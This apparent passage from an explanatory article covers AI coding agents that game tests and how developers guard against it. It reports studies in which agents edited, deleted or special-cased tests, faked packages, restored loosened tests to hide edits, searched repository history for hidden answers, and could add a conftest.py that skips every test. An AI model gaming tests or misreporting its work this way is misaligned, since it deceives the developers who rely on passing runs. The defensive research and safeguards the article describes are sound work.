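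Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, regards this scepticism as an important safeguard while agents become more autonomous, ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026) reports. It is a safeguard only if sceptical developers check the code. A January 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells code review tools, suggests that many don't always do so. Of its 1,149 respondents, 4% fully trusted AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% fully agreed that they always check it before committing, according to Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It*. Developers who check most changes might also decline to "fully agree", so the headline of ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'*, that nearly half of developers don't check, goes too far. In the same survey, 38% said that reviewing AI-generated code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's.

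The surveys can show how widespread conditional trust is, but none of these published results measures how much of the distrust comes from weakened tests. The most common complaint in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, chosen by 66% of respondents, was about AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", which describes ordinary bugs at least as well as gamed tests. The surveys also cover AI tools other than coding agents, such as chatbots.

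### Reasons to keep some trust

A developer who finds a tampered test in a diff has also learned that reading diffs works. In the invented example, if the developer finds 9 of the 12 gamed changes and rejects them, 79 changes remain and 70 of them are right, or 89%. How reassuring this is depends on *c*, the share of gamed changes that the developer's reading catches:

*expected number missed = number found × (1 − c) ÷ c*

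If a developer catches three in four gamed changes, finding nine suggests that three more were missed. A catch rate of one in four suggests that three were missed for each one found. Hardly any developers know *c*, the share they catch, and reading diffs won't reveal a test that the agent loosened, ran and then restored, as Ghosh saw Claude Sonnet 5.5 do.

Editing a test can also be a proper correction that makes the suite stronger. Zilberfeld (2026), in *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, writes that his agent declared its own tests wrong and rewrote them seven times in a single build. One of the tests was supposed to recreate a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two operations happens first, but it never did.

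Zilberfeld found the race problem only because he asked Claude to search the build logs for tests it had judged wrong. Normally he checks whether the tests pass and doesn't read the logs. He says this looks like trust, but calls it "a bet". He accepts only the test run as proof because it is deterministic, whereas the agent's judgement about whether the test or the code is at fault is hidden and may differ tomorrow. His distinction is useful, but a passing run after a test is rewritten proves only that the code agrees with the new test, and someone still has to decide whether that test is right.

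Automated review can take over part of that decision. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model was highly effective at detecting gaming in unambiguous cases, and that adding held-out tests improved detection very little. Someone who knows what the code should do still has to judge the ambiguous cases, such as a rewritten test with a reasonable explanation.

Newer models may also game tests less. Vincent's deletions and those of Beck's complaints that have dates are from 2025, and Vincent's agent has since stopped making such deletions. The experiments in the previous section showed no clear trend, and Zhang's data from real sessions don't allow comparisons between models, so neither settles the question.

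Better models should reduce the damage even if they game the same share of their failures. Suppose an agent gets 90 changes in 100 right, the tests catch 8 of the 10 wrong ones, and the agent games 4 of those 8. Gaming still triples the number of wrong changes that pass, from 2 to 6, as it did for the weaker agent, from 6 to 18. But the share of passing changes that are right falls only from 98% to 94%. Spot checks also become less likely to find the gamed changes, since a developer who reads one passing diff in ten has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none of the four.

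## Protecting the tests from the agent

Developers who read only a sample of diffs will miss some changes that game the tests, so they also try to prevent gaming or make it useless. The weakest protections depend on the model following an instruction, while the strongest keep a copy of the tests where the agent can't read or change it.

### A written instruction

The cheapest protection is a few lines in the prompt or in the instruction file that the agent loads:

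```
Do not edit, delete or skip existing tests.
Do not write code for particular test inputs.
If a test contradicts the request, stop and tell me which one and why.
```

The first line does little by itself. Every prompt that Zhong and colleagues compared in 2025, even the loosest, forbade changes to the tests, and the Claude models still did most of their gaming by editing them. The third line helps more, though how much depends on the model and the task. These are the gaming rates on tasks with contradictory tests:

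| Protection | Kind of task | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose prompt | Single functions | 92% | Over 85% | – |
| Prompt to stop and explain | Single functions | 1% | 33% | – |
| Loose prompt | Real projects | 66% | – | 55% |
| Prompt to stop and explain | Real projects | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| The same, plus a command that ends the run | Real projects | 9% | 12% | Much smaller drop |

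On the single functions, the choice of prompt made no significant difference to how many of the original, solvable problems the models solved.

Results from newer models support the second line. When Ghosh added the sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" to the prompt of Claude Sonnet 5.5, the number of impossible tasks it gamed fell from 22 of 60 to 1. Three sentences that forbade nothing also reduced gaming. Sonnet gamed 8 tasks when told that an AI reviewer would read the session, 6 when told that a person would review the work, and 6 when told only "This session is recorded." It solved 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks with these three sentences, compared with 29 without them, although a sample of 30 would reveal only a large loss.

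Ghosh also checked whether such a notice only makes the model hide its gaming. He gave Sonnet an extra command line and told it, falsely, that nobody recorded what happened there. It gamed 4 of the 60 tasks, none through that command line. These results come from one model writing single functions. For Claude Opus 4.7, the website All Things How reports that gaming fell from 45% to 12.5% with an instruction against it, a much larger drop than for Opus 4.6.

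An agent can also break a rule it has just quoted. Matter added a rule against faking missing packages to the prompt of SetupX, an agent that installs whatever a project needs to run its tests. With the model Qwen3.5-Plus, 15 of 24 runs still faked the package, compared with all 16 runs without the rule. In one of those 15 runs, the agent noted that the rule forbade a fake, then described its own fake as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". When Matter put the rule in the project's contributor guide, 21 of 24 runs broke it, and many agents never opened the file.

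### A way to stop and report

An instruction works better if the agent also has another option when a test blocks it. For example, the agents in the last row of the table above could submit a fixed phrase that asked for a human and ended the run.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested a similar idea on eight newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents worked on the nine puzzles with faulty tests that Gabor and colleagues used. Some agents had a tool for reporting a problem to an independent reader, some had a policy file that prohibited editing tests and hard-coding answers, and some had both.

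| Protection | Runs with gaming |
|---|---|
| None | 23.6% |
| One-line instruction | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Policy file | 9.7% |
| Policy file and reporting tool | 5.3% |

With both, six of the eight models never gamed the tests, and the two Gemini models accounted for all 19 remaining cases. The combination had no detectable effect on cost or on the share of problems solved. The agents often noticed the faults without it, too. Across all conditions, they raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of runs, but mentioned one in their final answers in only 11.8%.

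These rates probably overstate everyday gaming, because Gomez continued only with models that gamed at least 8% of the time without protection. She also counted every edited test file as gaming, but in 70 of the 95 runs where the agent edited a test without permission, its code was correct.

Matter gave his own small agent the same tool and policy, again with a package it could not get, and then tried stricter versions. The table shows in how many of 16 runs the agent faked the package.

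| Protection | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| Policy file | 16 | 16 |
| Policy file and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy file that also forbids fake packages | 14 | 3 |
| The same, with the reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Prompt to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| The same, with a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

The combination that worked best for Gomez had no effect with Qwen here, probably because her policy didn't mention replacement packages. Developers therefore have to list each forbidden act, and will sometimes miss some.

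The rest of the prompt also affects what the agent does. Matter moved his most successful combination into Repo2Run, another setup agent, whose prompt repeatedly reminds the model to pass the tests. All 16 runs still faked the package. None did after he turned every action into a proper tool call, replaced the prompt and removed the reminder, but he made the last two changes together and can't separate their effects. If a project's instruction file calls failing tests unacceptable, as Vincent's did, a later line telling the agent to stop and ask may have little effect.

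The main cost is delay, since an agent that stops at midnight waits until somebody reads its report.

### Committing the tests first and reading their diff

Git provides a protection that does not depend on the model's cooperation. The developer commits the approved tests before the agent starts on the code, and notes the commit's identifier, say `4f2a91c`. When the agent has finished, two commands list everything that has happened to the tests:

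```
git add -A
git diff 4f2a91c -- tests/
```

Naming the commit is important because a plain `git diff` prints nothing if the agent has committed its work. It makes sense to read the test diff before the code diff, since an edited test changes what a passing run means. If the test diff is empty, the tests are still the ones the developer approved.

After a large change, simple counts can show where to look first. Take the two discount tests, at $100 and $200, and the ways an agent might weaken the second one:

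| What the agent did to the $200 test | Tests found | Tests skipped | Assertion lines removed / added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Deleted it | 1 | 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Skipped it | 2 | 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Changed 180 to 190 | 2 | 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Loosened `== 180` to `< 200` | 2 | 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Replaced `sale_price` with a fake | 2 | 0 | 0 / 0 |

pytest reports the first two numbers, and a search of the diff gives the third. Removed and added assertions need separate counts because a changed value cancels out in the total. The counts also move when somebody rewrites tests for a good reason, so they are better at choosing which files to read than at rejecting a change automatically.

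All this takes a few minutes. It doesn't reveal special-casing in the code or an edit that the agent undid before finishing, so the developer still has to run the tests afterwards. None of the experiments discussed here measured how much the habit helps.

### Refusing edits to test files

Agent tools can block an edit before it happens. In Claude Code, a developer can deny edits to everything under `tests/` in the permission settings, or write a hook that inspects each edit and rejects those to test files. But a rule for the editing tool may not cover everything the agent can run, so the agent could still write a short script that changes a test file.

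It is safer to have the operating system block edits to the tests, for example by running the agent in a container (an isolated environment on the same machine) where the test folder is read-only. The files that control how the tests run also have to be read-only. pytest automatically loads a `conftest.py` file in the project's main folder, and an agent can add a few lines there to skip every test without changing the test folder.

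Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of read-only tests by undoing any changes agents made to the tests before scoring. The agents could still solve ordinary tasks, and the measure worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1. On real projects with contradictory tests, Opus 4.1 gamed 50% of the tasks, and the Claude models did at least 79% of their gaming by editing tests. If read-only tests stopped all of those edits and Opus 4.1 didn't switch to another method, it would still game roughly 10% of the tasks. GPT-5 used four methods, only one of which was editing tests, and each accounted for more than 14% of its gaming. Read-only tests therefore couldn't have prevented at least 42% of its gaming.

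The lock also blocks legitimate updates. If the shop changes its discount, an agent that cannot update the old test cannot both apply the new discount and pass the test. The agent therefore needs a way to stop and report the conflict, and somebody must be available to unlock the file. Developers can avoid some of these conflicts by updating the tests for a new rule before locking them, either themselves or in a separate session.

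*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide to designing benchmark tasks for agents that work from the command line, recommends giving agents unrestricted access so that they don't waste time on permissions. It also recommends copying the tests in just before running them. Developers can do much the same with CI.

### Requiring a person's approval

A team can let the agent propose changes to tests but require a person to accept them. On GitHub, a file named `CODEOWNERS` assigns folders to people, and a setting on the shared branch blocks a pull request until an owner of the changed files approves it. The file should cover the test folder, the test settings and the scripts that CI runs. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so this method doesn't work for a developer who works alone and whose agent uses the same account.

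Human approval can catch problems that a lock can't, because a person can judge whether the shop really has changed its discount. It takes reviewers' time, since agents' pull requests often change test code. A team can save effort by reviewing removed and altered assertions closely and new tests more quickly.

A second language model can do a first reading, but it is much less reliable on large changes. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 the records of sessions in which an agent had certainly gamed the tests. The models recognised 86–89% of the cases on single functions, but on real projects Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one case, an agent had to stop Django, a web framework, from using two outdated option names, but a faulty test expected an outdated name to take priority. The agent wrote code that gave it priority and justified this as backward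 compatibility. The reviewing model accepted the justification, and a developer reading quickly might too.

Ghosh's results are better. His reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55 special cases and flagged 5 of 202 honest solutions. But the tasks were single functions, and none of the agents had tried to hide what they had done.

### Running an untouched copy in CI

A CI server can ignore the agent's version of the tests altogether. For each pull request, it takes the proposed code, throws away the proposed tests and restores those from the shared branch:

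```
rm -rf tests
git checkout origin/main -- tests pytest.ini
pytest tests
```

Deleting the folder first removes anything the agent added to it. The server should treat a `conftest.py` outside the folder the same way. It can run the agent's new tests in a separate job.

Restoring the original tests before the check runs makes any tampering with them useless for passing it. It doesn't stop special-casing, because the agent can still read the tests while it works. On GitHub, a pull request can also normally change the file that defines its own checks, so changes to that file should require an owner's approval.

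Researchers who train and grade agents take further precautions. For training, *One to More, More to One* (2026) takes only the agent's changes to the source code, applies them to the original project in a new container, and then adds tests the agent has never seen. The benchmark *sudo L7* (2026) collects the agent's changes without relying on the project's Git settings, which an agent could alter to hide an edit. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* reports that an audit of five public benchmarks found that agents could game over 15% of the tasks, in some cases by altering the programming language's standard library or replacing whole programs on the machine. Running the tests on a fresh server avoids these alterations, since only the project's own files reach it.

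The drawback again arises when the intended behaviour changes, because the old test fails on the correct new code and the pull request needs an exception. But the team can use these failures to see which pull requests most need a person's attention. If the old tests all pass, the agent's edits have not hidden a failure that those tests would have caught. A loosened assertion could still enter the shared branch and fail to protect later changes, so a person should at least look at the removed assertion lines.

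### Held-out tests

Of these protections, only held-out tests work directly against special-casing, because an agent can't write a special case for an input it doesn't know. If the shop's developer holds back a test at $300, code with a special case for $200 passes the visible tests but fails the hidden one. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests in their experiments, successful gaming fell to nearly zero.

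Hiding the tests also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks, because they lost the feedback in the failure messages and the details of expected behaviour in the tests. Hidden tests can also fail correct code if they call a function by a name that was not in the request. A compromise is to show the agent some of the tests and keep others for the final verdict, as Gomez did with a 70/30 split. The developer can publish the names of the functions that the hidden tests call while keeping the inputs and expected results private.

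If a hidden test fails, telling the agent "prices above $200 come out wrong" gives it something to work on without revealing the answer. If the developer pastes in the whole test, it is no longer hidden, and the developer needs a new one to check the agent's next attempt. Somebody also has to write and maintain this second set of tests, which is probably worthwhile for price calculations but not for page layout.

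Hidden tests should also be kept on a machine or in an account that the agent can't use. *One to More, More to One* reports that in trial runs without restrictions, agents searched the project's full history, read later commits, connected to the original repository and looked for the fix on public hosting sites. An agent could therefore find a hidden test on another branch of the same repository or in a second worktree.

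### Mutation testing: is the suite worth protecting?

A protected test suite keeps whatever gaps it already had. Mutation testing looks for those gaps by putting small faults, called mutants, into correct code and running the tests on each one. If every test still passes, the mutant has survived and the suite cannot detect that fault.

The correct last line of the shop's function is `return price * 0.9`. To try the method by hand, a developer changes it to the flat discount, `return price - 10`, and runs the suite. If the only test is at $100, the run passes, so the suite is too weak. The developer adds the test at $200, sees it fail on the mutant, and restores the correct line.

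Tools can produce mutants automatically, usually by swapping an operator or changing a number:

| Last line of the function | Result at $100 (test expects 90) | Result at $200 (test expects 180) |
|---|---|---|
| `return price / 0.9` | 111.11, caught | 222.22, caught |
| `return price + 0.9` | 100.90, caught | 200.90, caught |
| `return price * 1.9` | 190, caught | 380, caught |
| `return price - 10` | 90, survives | 190, caught |

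The usual summary is a score:

*mutation score = mutants caught ÷ mutants that change the program's behaviour*

A tool that generated only the first three mutants would give the single test at $100 a score of 100%. A tool that makes one change at a time won't generate the flat discount, which requires changing the operator and the number together. A high score therefore reflects only the faults that the tool generated. For important code, it helps to add a few mutants by hand that reflect likely misreadings of the request.

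Comparing mutation results from before and after the agent's work can also reveal weakened tests that the counts miss. If the function is correct and an agent loosens the $200 assertion to `< 200`, the suite still passes, but the flat-discount mutant, which used to fail, now survives. The same happens if the agent replaces the function with a fake inside the test, because the test then never runs the mutated code.

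Mutation testing is slow because every mutant needs its own test run. With 300 mutants and a suite that takes two minutes, that takes ten hours. Mutating only the lines in the diff, and running only the tests that reach them, makes it practical for a single change. Some mutants also behave like the original code, so no test can catch them. If a function took 10% off a price but returned 0 for any price below zero, changing `price < 0` to `price <= 0` would make no difference, because 10% off 0 is still 0. Someone has to recognise such mutants and leave them out.

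Using a separate tool, or having a developer plant the faults, is better than asking the agent to do all this, because neither depends on how thoroughly the agent carries out the request. Luu named mutation testing and other techniques in prompts, and none of them improved results by much.

### When the agent says that a test is wrong

Even with locks, approvals and reporting tools, a person eventually has to deal with a failing test that the agent calls wrong. There is some reason to take the agent's claim seriously, since 153 of the 154 reports in Gomez's experiment identified the real fault. But all nine puzzles in that part of the experiment had faulty tests, so the figure doesn't show how often agents would report a sound test as faulty. Matter's results are a little reassuring, since no agent reported a problem on the project that it could set up properly.

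The following procedure suits a test that existed before the session or that the developer has approved:

1. **Stop the work on that test and leave it unchanged.** Ask the agent which result the test expects, which result the request implies, and why the two conflict.
2. **Check the requirement at its source.** This means the written request or the person who sets the prices, not the agent's summary. Working out one example by hand is often enough, such as what a $200 item should cost.
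3. **Decide what is wrong.** The agent's claim that the test is wrong is only one of several possibilities, as the table below shows.
4. **Decide who may change the test.** It should be someone who knows the requirement. A developer can let the agent type the correction, provided that the developer has settled the expected value and reads the diff.
5. **Change the test in a commit of its own and record why.** A message such as "Expect $190 for a $200 item: shop returned to flat $10 discount, confirmed by sales" explains the edit to a colleague who finds it a year later.
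6. **Run the corrected test on the old code and on the new.** If the behaviour has changed, it should fail on the old code. If only the test was wrong, it should pass on both.

In the shop's case, the answer to the second step largely settles the third:

| What a $200 item should cost | Test expects | Code returns | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 (10% off) | $180 | $190 | The code |
| $190 ($10 off) | $180 | $190 | The test |
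| $170 (15% off) | $180 | $190 | Both |

Zilberfeld adds two cases that comparing numbers won't reveal. The test may not run the code at all, or its design may prevent it from checking what it should. In either case, changing the expected value would be a mistake because the test needs rewriting.

The procedure would be far too slow for every test an agent drafts, such as those Zilberfeld's agent rewrote during a single build. An agent can revise its drafts freely until the developer has read and committed them. After that, the developer should expect a reason for every change.
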